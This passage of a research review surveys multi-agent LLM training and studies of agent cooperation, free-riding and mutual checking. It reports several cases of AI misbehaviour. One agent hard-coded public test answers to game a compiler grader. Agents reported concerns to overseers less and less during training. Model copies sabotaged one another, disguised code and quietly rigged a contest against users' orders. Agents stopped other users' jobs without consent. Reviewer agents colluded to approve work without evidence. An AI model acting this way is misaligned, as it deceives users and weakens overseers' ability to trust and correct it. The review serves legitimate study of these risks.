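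| Set-up | Average | Office work (JobBench) | Olympiad proofs | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 48.3% |
| One agent, as much text as the team | 55.9% | 33.0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| Eight separate agents, one answer picked | 55.5% | 25.2% | 34.8% | 49.4% |
| CEO with up to eight specialists | 56.3% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 41.6% |

Most of the team's advantage over one agent came from writing more, since a single agent that wrote as much did nearly as well. The clearer benefit was speed. The team took about a third as long as that single agent and just over half as long as the eight separate agents, according to a calculation that ignores delays on busy servers.

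Training seems to have taught Avalon to work in this kind of team. It scored 3.6 points higher on average as a team than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower as a team, but it may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation.

The experiments did not include teams in which each agent received its own estimated credit, or a model trained only as a single agent on the same tasks with the same computation. They show that teams can improve when trained on one shared score, but not that other reward rules would have done worse.

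### Signs of idleness and deception

Zarov and colleagues didn't measure idleness or deception within teams, but their turn counts provide some evidence about idleness. On long tasks, the total number of turns grew with the number of specialists N as N^0.80. The fitted exponent would be about 0.73 if the CEO and each specialist took a fixed number of turns regardless of team size, so agents in larger teams weren't less active.

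Active specialists weren't necessarily useful, though. Lines of code grew only as N^0.41, so teams with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as teams with one. This was partly because many tasks had a fixed specification and needed only so much code. Output grew as N^0.31 on those tasks, compared with N^0.66 on open-ended ones. Some specialists also tested code instead of writing it. Rerunning tasks with one specialist removed would show more directly whether its work mattered.

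Agents became more helpful during training. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%. Attempts also became almost twice as long, which gave agents more opportunities to do both. At constant hourly rates, the extra time alone would have raised the first share to about 18% and the second to about 63%. Longer attempts therefore explain little of the rise in helping, but most of the rise in the share of teams with a review. However, the amount of review text per hour tripled, which is better evidence that agents reviewed more.

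These reviews caught false claims, but the published examples look like honest mistakes. In one, an agent reported that its design scored 0.168, a reviewer recalculated the score as 0.001, and the agent agreed that its script had a bug. The shared score also gave members little reason to deceive one another.

Deceiving the grader could raise every member's reward, because the team shared one score. One team had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. An agent instead used an existing compiler to compute the answers to the public test programs and stored them in a table. The submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest one. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to 114 sets of environments during training, many to close loopholes like this one.

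### Training every agent or only the planner

Developers who doubt that one shared score is enough to train every agent can estimate each agent's contribution, for example with counterfactual credit. They can also train only one agent, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to a hundred workers. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot trained the planner and froze the workers because it was unclear which agents deserved credit and training was unstable. Freezing the workers keeps them from learning to be idle, but also from learning to cooperate better.

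Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, give a reason to train all the agents together. In their simplified two-turn game, an agent can give its best answer immediately or share a rough idea that helps only if its partner shares one too. Suppose the immediate answer earns 0.6 and the rough idea 0.4, but two rough ideas lead to a solution worth 1 in the second turn. If the partner shares with probability π, sharing pays when

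π × (1 − 0.6) ≥ 0.6 − 0.4, or π ≥ 0.5.

An agent trained with an uncooperative partner learns not to cooperate, even when both would gain if they changed together. Similarly, a planner trained with frozen workers could learn to delegate only as much as suits the workers' existing behavior.

In the full system, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the average score of all agents' later answers. With three agents, three rounds and equal weight on each round, each teammate's scores count 0.4 times as much as the agent's own in the reward for a first-round answer. This ratio falls to 0.25 in the second round and zero in the last, when no other agent will read the answer.

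So an agent that misleads its teammates early on lowers its own reward. Park and colleagues also gave agents incentives to correct or persuade others in discussion. They report that training agents together improved collaboration, including on kinds of tasks not in the training set, but training them separately was not enough.

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a purer team reward. Its method, MAGRPO, gives two agents the same joint score and advantage, but each agent has its own weights. In the coding experiments, one agent wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's work. On problems chosen because they could be divided, the trained pair passed 71% of tests, compared with 40% for the same pair before training and 63% for a single, larger model.

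The main function also used the helper function properly much more often, but the reward included a bonus for this. In many solutions, the main agent added a backup for the helper's work, so a solution that used the helper function may not have needed it. In a separate writing experiment, the reward measured features such as length and the number of transition words, which are weak evidence of whether the agents wrote well together.

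DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, added two terms to the team reward without dividing it. Zarov and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, received the team's outcome reward plus a collaboration bonus, minus a latency penalty that grows with the time taken. The penalty makes parallel work valuable, as Avalon's time limit does, but it also rewards a team for finishing early. The bonus could get agents to work together before they have learned that it helps, but if it rewards communication itself, it could also encourage useless messages.

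### Rewarding messages that inform teammates

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSIR, a method that gives credit to individual messages instead. CoSIR trains agents on a game in which a team of two to four must choose the best of four options. A table rates each option as −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the option with the highest total is best. Each agent sees only part of the table, so the agents have to share ratings and ask for the ones they lack.

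A program looks at every complete table that fits what an agent currently knows, and calculates the share in which each option is best. This gives the probability P that a well-informed reasoner in the agent's position would assign to the correct option. The team's surprisal, a measure of how far its members are from knowing the answer, is

−(log₂ P₁ + log₂ P₂ + … + log₂ Pₙ).

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this total. If a rating raises the probability that one teammate assigns to the correct option from 20% to 40%, and another teammate's from 50% to 80%, the message is worth log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.6, or about 1.7 bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already has is worth nothing. This measure resembles counterfactual credit because it compares what the team knows with and without the message.

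The program values a question by how much a truthful answer would help. It also scores agents privately on whether they choose the option their information favors and whether they add up the ratings correctly. These private scores encourage agents to use what teammates tell them.

One model plays every member of the team. At each turn it writes 16 possible messages, and the program scores all of them but continues the conversation with one chosen at random. Training can therefore compare messages written for the same situation, without waiting to see whether the team wins.

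Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven tasks outside the training game, including math problems, logic puzzles and questions that required facts from several documents. They also trained each model in the same game using only the team's final result. The table shows average scores across the seven tasks.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the team's result | Trained with information rewards |
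|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% |

The information rewards beat the plain team result for all three models and improved every model's score on every task. Part of the advantage may have come from the rewards for choosing and adding correctly rather than from the credit for messages.

### Does this reward honesty?

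By itself, the surprisal formula rewards informative messages, even an invented rating that happens to point teammates toward the correct option. CoSIR therefore gives a positive reward only if a statement is true and the agent had evidence for it, either from its own part of the table or from a teammate. A lucky guess gets no reward, and an invented rating reduces the reward by 0.05, with a further penalty if it misleads teammates.

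With this check, the reward favors honest statements, but it does less to prevent selective silence. Suppose the best option has one poor rating. Revealing that rating can temporarily make the option look worse, so the agent earns no credit and loses the standard 0.01 for making a statement, which it could avoid by saying nothing. An agent that hasn't yet identified the best option should still share what it knows, because true information helps on average. But once an agent is confident of the answer, it has a slight incentive to mention only facts that support that answer. Silence is less attractive when a teammate asks for a rating, because ignoring the request reduces the agent's reward by 0.10 per turn.

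After training, agents shared more of their private facts, with the largest model disclosing 74.3% in one test, up from 68.5%. Across three tasks, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information barely changed, going from 18.5% to 18.7%. None of these figures measures lying, and no agent in the training game had a reason to mislead its team. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs known facts and a computable value for each message, which most real tasks lack.

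### How shared weights help with credit

A shared score is easier to learn from when members also share weights. In the earlier example, where each agent writes one section of a report, an agent with its own weights in a team of N needs about 100 × N attempts to measure the benefit of checking its section.

If all N agents use the same weights and face the same decision, each attempt tests the decision N times. Training can compare attempts in which many members checked with attempts in which few did. The signal and the noise then both grow in proportion to N, so about 100 attempts are enough for a team of any size. If only some members face the decision, the number needed is roughly

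100 × team size / number of members who face it.

In a team with one planner and nine workers, evaluating a habit that all the workers share takes about 110 attempts. Evaluating a planner habit with the same effect on the score takes about 1,000, as many as it would if the agents had separate weights.

This may help explain why sharing a model didn't prevent laziness in ReMA's solver. ReMA had one planner and one solver, so neither had a teammate in the same role. This also fits Sunehag and colleagues' earlier finding that using one network for both players prevented laziness in a hard corridor task.

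The StarCraft results that Zarov and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. StarCraft is a strategy game, and in the version used to test cooperation, each agent controls one unit in a battle. Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in 2020 and Chao Yu and colleagues in 2022 trained agents with shared weights on the team's reward alone, and the agents performed as well as those trained with methods designed to assign credit to individual agents. Many units in these battles are of the same type and face similar decisions, conditions in which sharing weights should help most.

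Guo and colleagues found that sharing weights doesn't remove an incentive to free-ride. Sharing weights can also spread bad behavior from one agent to the others. If training reinforces one specialist's empty messages because its team did well, every agent becomes more likely to send them.

Avalon and the StarCraft agents show that an unmodified team reward can be enough when members share weights. But experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that it uses experience inefficiently. All their agents shared weights too, yet the unmodified team reward produced gains of only 0.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for the information rewards. More games might have narrowed the gap, because they collected only 60 between model updates, whereas each of Avalon's last training steps used about 14,400 attempts. Zarov and colleagues say their method needed large batches of attempts, and they are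 unsure whether it would work for teams of hundreds.

### What Avalon learned about cooperation in general

Training on a shared reward didn't make Avalon cooperative in every setting. Zarov and colleagues also tested versions of the model from different stages of training in a public goods game, where agents could keep tokens for themselves. Average contributions rose from 49% of the tokens at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

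In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who chose to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% during training. Agents increasingly justified the safe choice by citing the risk that others wouldn't cooperate, but they didn't mention self-interest more often. Avalon's teammates in training had always shared its reward, so it had little practice judging whether to trust agents with separate payoffs.

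Agents also became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. In one test, agents could take control away from a human committee. None did, but while they raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run at step 50, they did so in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onward. In a test where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, reports to the humans in charge fell from 77% of runs to none. Reports about an unsafe product fell from 68% to under 40%, but later partly recovered.

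Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. As in the robot colonies, a reward for the team's result gives members no reason to be honest with outsiders. Avalon's agents still almost always refused to take part in the harmful acts, so a safety test limited to harmful actions would have missed the decline in reporting.

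## Copies of one model given shared or conflicting goals

The agents in Avalon all ran on the same model and shared one score. Deployed agents are often copies of the same model too, but each copy gets its goal from whoever writes its prompt. Do copies still cooperate when their goals differ?

In the robot colonies, robots with identical genomes evolved honest signals even under individual selection, but only because a robot that helped its copies left more copies of the genome they shared. Copies of one model are as closely related as those robots were, but no such selection takes place while a deployed agent works. Helping another copy doesn't make the agent more numerous or change its weights, and it may set back the task in its prompt.

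### Three copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test in which three copies of one Claude model had four hours per run to convert the same Python program to another language. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language and didn't mention the other copies. The program could end up in only one language, so their goals conflicted.

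Copies of every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They blocked one another's access, shut down one another's work and sometimes disguised their own code as another copy's. The disguises were deception as well as sabotage, because they misled the other copies to benefit the copy using them. The copies had the same weights and nearly the same task, but having different target languages was enough to cause the conflict.

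Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- Truce: all three copies agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Force: one copy locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one copy refused to continue.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Every run used identical copies of one model, so being identical can't explain the difference between models. Anthropic suspects the difference is partly due to how consistently a model considers what the others are trying to do. The experiment didn't test groups of different models, so copies may still make peace somewhat more easily than unlike agents would.

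The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos models, one copy locked the others out first and restored their access later. Truces also varied in how well they served the users. In many, the agents removed their hostile code, apologized and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the copies settled the conflict with a contest to see which language performed best. The copy assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The losing copies then gave up on their own users' orders, although no user had agreed to the contest.

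### Acting alike without cooperating

One argument for why copies should cooperate is that they are alike. If two copies always make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. The same reasoning applies to the public goods game.

Anthropic's agents made the same choices, but they didn't reach this conclusion. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

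Similarity can also make it harder for copies to divide work. When 30 copies began building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. A task like Clean Up, where some agents must clean while others pick apples, could be hard for agents that tend to make the same first move. Copies did cooperate when each of them benefited. For example, sellers told to maximize their own profits quickly agreed on minimum prices.

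### One budget and many users

Only one copy could succeed in the language experiment. Paliskara and colleagues studied milder conflicts, in which agents had separate goals but could compromise. In their shared-budget task, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs their computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a token budget that can't cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Agents can message one another and shrink or stop any researcher's jobs, including those run by other agents.

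The score is the value of the work finished by morning, as a percentage of the best possible total. Work for a higher-priority user counts for more. Some jobs are worth doing in part. In one type, the first three of ten parts supply 63% of the value, so a team may score higher by running the most valuable parts of several jobs than by finishing one.

Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams that had one agent per user. They also tested teams that shared a clinic's calendar or a queue for merging software fixes before a deadline. The measure of success differs between tasks, so the only valid comparison is between the last two columns of the same row.

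| Shared resource | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merge queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants placed group food orders or made group bookings. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The budget, clinic and assistant tasks make up MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios.

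A coordinator knows every user's request and tries to serve them all, while each team member starts with one user's request and no shared goal. The gap between the coordinator and the team therefore reflects divided information and divided goals, not only the number of agents.

### Stalling is not free-riding

In the budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4. Each team size used different scenarios, so differences in the jobs or budgets may explain part of the decline in both shares.

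These idle agents had little to gain from what looked like free-riding, because their own users' jobs would go undone unless someone else ran them. Selfish agents would be expected to overuse a shared budget rather than leave it unused. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs should run.

Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with late starts and especially with tokens used on jobs that never finished. Some of that waste could come from selfishness, because agents that all rush to start their own jobs can use up the budget before the jobs are done, but poor planning would produce the same result.

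Some agents interfered with their teammates. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that stops a low-value job to make room for a valuable one harms one user but helps the group, so it isn't defecting at the team's expense.

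In the clinic, agents often failed by being too accommodating. An urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. When patients gave all their information in one call, 75% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams missed got an appointment on a later day. Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could communicate only through the calendar and patient notes, but 69.5% of the time when they could also message one another.

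The personal assistants had a simpler problem with messages, which often arrived after the agent had placed the order. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of runs.

False statements are harder to classify. At least one assistant made an unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. A Claude model made these judgments, and nobody checked them against human ones. The analysis also doesn't establish whether the claims helped the speaker or lowered the group's success, so they may have been mistakes rather than deception.

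### What a lead and stated priorities changed

Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the Claude teams in the budget task. They gave it no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value by the end of the night. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, every version beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in the largest teams.

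The purely advisory leads succeeded even though an agent intent on defecting could have ignored advice that was bad for its own user, so these agents apparently needed direction more than new incentives. But the lead was both an organizer and the only agent whose goal covered all the users. Giving every agent that goal, without adding a lead, would show which change mattered more.

The merge queue comes closer to such a test. Without guidance, teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first only 19–49% of the time, no better than chance, while the coordinator did so 97–100% of the time. With a lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last fix, teams of both Claude models achieved 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, as did Sonnet 5 agents once the researchers also told them to drop the last fix. The researchers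 ran the full combination only five times in each of three scenarios, but the results suggest that most of these agents would yield to a more important fix if they knew which one it was.

In the clinic, the most effective instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from any caller and book before ending the call. They raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%, although the coordinator apparently didn't have the same instructions.

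Leads didn't help everywhere. Among the personal assistants, letting only a lead place the order rescued 47.4% of failed Opus 5 runs, but rerunning them without changes rescued 45.5%. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1%. Anthropic found that naming one agent "CEO" made little difference when teams built a fantasy game. A lead seems to help most when the team hasn't decided on its priorities, and much less when agents haven't read a message or can't combine their work.

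### Compatible tasks that fail when combined

Separate goals can cause problems even when they don't conflict. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so both agents could succeed. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a separate machine, but they could message each other. A pair passed only if its combined code passed the tests for both features.

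Later experiments have repeated the comparison with newer models. The CooperBench site (2026) reported results for GPT-5.5 in May, including teams with a lead that combined the code. In September, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs whose members proposed working rules that software then enforced. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, ParallACT, in which the two agents don't initially know about each other. Some of its tasks are complementary and need a common interface. Others are "contradictory": the obvious solutions clash, but a joint solution exists. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of the complementary tasks and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 57% and 16%. The table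 shows the results for CooperBench.

| Test | Model | One agent, both tasks | Two agents | Pair with a lead or enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, January | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | Not tested |
| CooperBench, January | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | Not tested |
| CooperBench, May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| CooperBench, 47 tasks, September | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |

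Plain pairs did worse than one agent in every row, although the gap for GPT-5.5 was only five percentage points. In the September test, agents under enforced rules completed only two more of the 47 tasks than a single agent did. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks as flawed, mostly because the tests required something the instructions didn't specify or because the two features conflicted. On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 still did best in a team with a lead (74.4%), followed by one agent (66.3%) and a plain pair (59.1%).

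Khatua and colleagues found that success on 46 tasks fell further as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each added agent brings another feature that could fail. If features failed independently at the two-agent rate, success would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The larger drop suggests that agents also interfered with one another more often.

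The pairs had no reason to defect, because neither feature counted unless both worked. In a manual review of 50 failures, the most common cause (42%) was an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said some code was finished when it was missing from the combined program, which misled its partner but gained the agent nothing.

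Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives a similar example. One agent warned that adding a section would cause a conflict, and its partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway. The partner's version included both agents' work, so the partner was apparently trying to help.

Splitting the work doesn't have to cause this much loss. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

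Combining the code was a major obstacle. In the May tests, 32% of plain pairs submitted identical code, because each agent had copied the other's changes and the two had ended up with only one feature. Teams with a lead avoided this because one agent had to produce a single working version. These teams also relied on shared records. With the lead still in place, removing the shared notes cut successes in a set of about 50 tasks from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut them to 20.

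In ParallACT, each agent's code usually passed the tests for its own request but failed when combined with its partner's. Telling an agent that another was working on the same code didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents often discussed the right issue but read messages too late or didn't follow the design they had agreed on. Each agent did what its own prompt asked, but having the same weights didn't give the agents a shared plan.

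Sharing a goal doesn't solve this problem by itself. Anthropic gave groups of four copies the task of choosing the better of two options, such as job candidates. No copy had a private interest in the wrong option, but the facts given to all four favored it, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17–36% of the time.

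### A thousand agents with one goal

The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem shows that copies can work together on a very large scale. Martin and colleagues gave the agents one goal and a lead to divide the work. The agents wrote their proofs in the language Lean and a computer checked each one, so a helper couldn't pass off a faulty proof as finished, and its teammates could rely on any correct one.

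These conditions prevented much of what went wrong in the other experiments. The final theorem determined which work mattered, so helpers didn't have to weigh one user's request against another's. The work also divided into statements that agents could prove separately. In an earlier proof, which Anthropic published in September, agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They recovered after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of what remained to be proved. Anthropic also kept a plain-language description of each statement there, which helped agents find and reuse one another's results.

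The November team took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the September team of dozens of agents, and used about a third as many output tokens. But the two runs differed in the model, the tools and the number of agents. The November team also started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, so the comparison doesn't show how much the larger team or its organization contributed.

The run also wasn't a controlled test of team reward. The agents had a shared goal in their prompts, but they weren't trained on the team's score during the run. The run wasn't compared with an otherwise identical team in which each helper had its own goal, or with one that had no lead. We also can't tell from the successful proof how many helpers did useful work, because in a team this large, some agents could easily have made up for others. A third of the September run's six billion tokens is about two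 million per agent, but that is an average, and hundreds of agents could have done very little.

A controlled test would keep the model, the statements, the lead and the database the same and change only the helpers' instructions. One team would aim to prove the theorem. In the other, each helper would try to get as many statements as possible accepted under its own name. If the second team hoarded easy statements or posted misleading notes, the goals in the prompts would be responsible, since both teams would use the same model.

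A shared goal may not make a team behave well toward others. In experiments with simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that agents with a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

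## Language-model agents that are meant to check one another

Worker bees stop one another from laying eggs, and AI agents could similarly police one another by fining free-riders or reviewing each other's work. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to punish free-riders in a public goods game.

### Joining a group that can punish

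Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Each group's contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In one of the groups, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either adds 1 to another member's payoff or subtracts 3 from it.

If all seven join this group, an agent gains about 15 by keeping its 20 tokens. One punishment token from each of the other six would remove 18, making free-riding unprofitable. But each of the six has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

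| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
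| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The last five rows list reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four models, although the figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from a single run each.

The table gives little evidence that punishment made the other models cooperate. Llama contributed the most but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Medium-effort o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and punished far more often, yet it contributed only 11 tokens. In the human experiment on which this design is based, people contributed 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded.

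*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a more direct test, comparing the same game with and without a punishment stage. Punishment raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered those of language-model agents, regardless of model size. Agents that contributed more were also punished more, even though the punishment was supposed to protect contributions.

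### Making cooperation pay

The gap between reasoning models and others may have closed since then. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in one-shot games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The prompts may explain part of the change, because those in *CoopEval* told each agent to maximize its own points, while those in the 2025 study gave agents no goal.

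Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games in four ways:

- Repetition: agents keep the same partners and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents get new partners each round and see those partners' recent records.
- Mediation: agents can let a mediator choose for them, following a public plan that depends on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: agents agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

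For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In theory, each of these rules can make full cooperation an equilibrium. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation six models achieved when they played in every combination. A score of 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods (three players) | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
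|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

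Repetition worked much better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, although in both games cooperating gives the others twice what the cooperator loses. This is probably because, as in the earlier simulations, withholding cooperation in a group also hurts those who contributed.

Contracts avoid this problem. In this public goods game, an agent loses 0.5 by contributing, so contributing becomes its best choice if a contract makes each of the other two agents pay it just over 0.25 for doing so. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out. Like a team share, the contract doesn't rely on teammates to retaliate.

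Reputation worked worst, and adding the records of partners' earlier partners lowered its average to 23%. Agents nearly always defected against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those with no record yet.

The models differed most under contracts and mediation. With mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash achieved 85–87% of the possible gain, GPT-5.2 76%, a small Qwen model 58% and GPT-4o 24%. With contracts, the Gemini versions earned 106% and 114%, more than full cooperation would have given them, because other agents paid them. Claude earned only 56%. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was lower than if everyone had defected, though this result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too generous.

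In another simulation, users switched to models that earned higher payoffs. Without any of the new rules, this switching lowered cooperation from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised cooperation to at least 99%, because these rules had given cooperation the higher payoff.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a similar result in a market of 18 agents. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public record. In the paper's own experiments, preventing defection also worked better than punishing it.

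Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Agents collude when they work together against the people or rules they are meant to serve. Collusion is a particular danger when agents review each other's work, because a reviewer is useful only if it is willing to refuse approval.

### When approval without evidence pays

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied collusion in a reviewing game that Xinrui Shi and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both complete a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of the partner's work. But the log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the rule requires both agents to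 reject.

The reward does not depend on whether the agents follow this rule. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. The agents in this study solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting work without evidence adds an average of 8.7 points to each agent's reward, while rejecting it adds 1.3. If both agents accept, each receives an average of 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both follow the rule.

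Approving without evidence would score higher even if each agent were rewarded only for its own verdict, since the choice would still be between 8.7 and 1.3 points. But under a shared reward, each agent also gains an average of 7.4 points when its partner stops insisting on the log, so neither has a reason to check the other.

A designer could add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner is right with probability p, the expected rewards without evidence are:

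accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting pays if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The extra penalty therefore has to exceed 1 when partners are right 60% of the time, about 11 at 87%, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. More competent partners produce less faulty work, so the penalty applies less often, and a careful reviewer loses points more often because more of the work it rejects is correct. Giving every rejection a reward of zero would halve the necessary penalty, but the penalty would still grow without limit as p approached 1.

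Results from ten models weakly support the same pattern. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, was at 82%. Task success and the rate of collusion correlate at about 0.46 across the models, which could easily be chance with so few of them.

### Rewarding the evidence

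Luo and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

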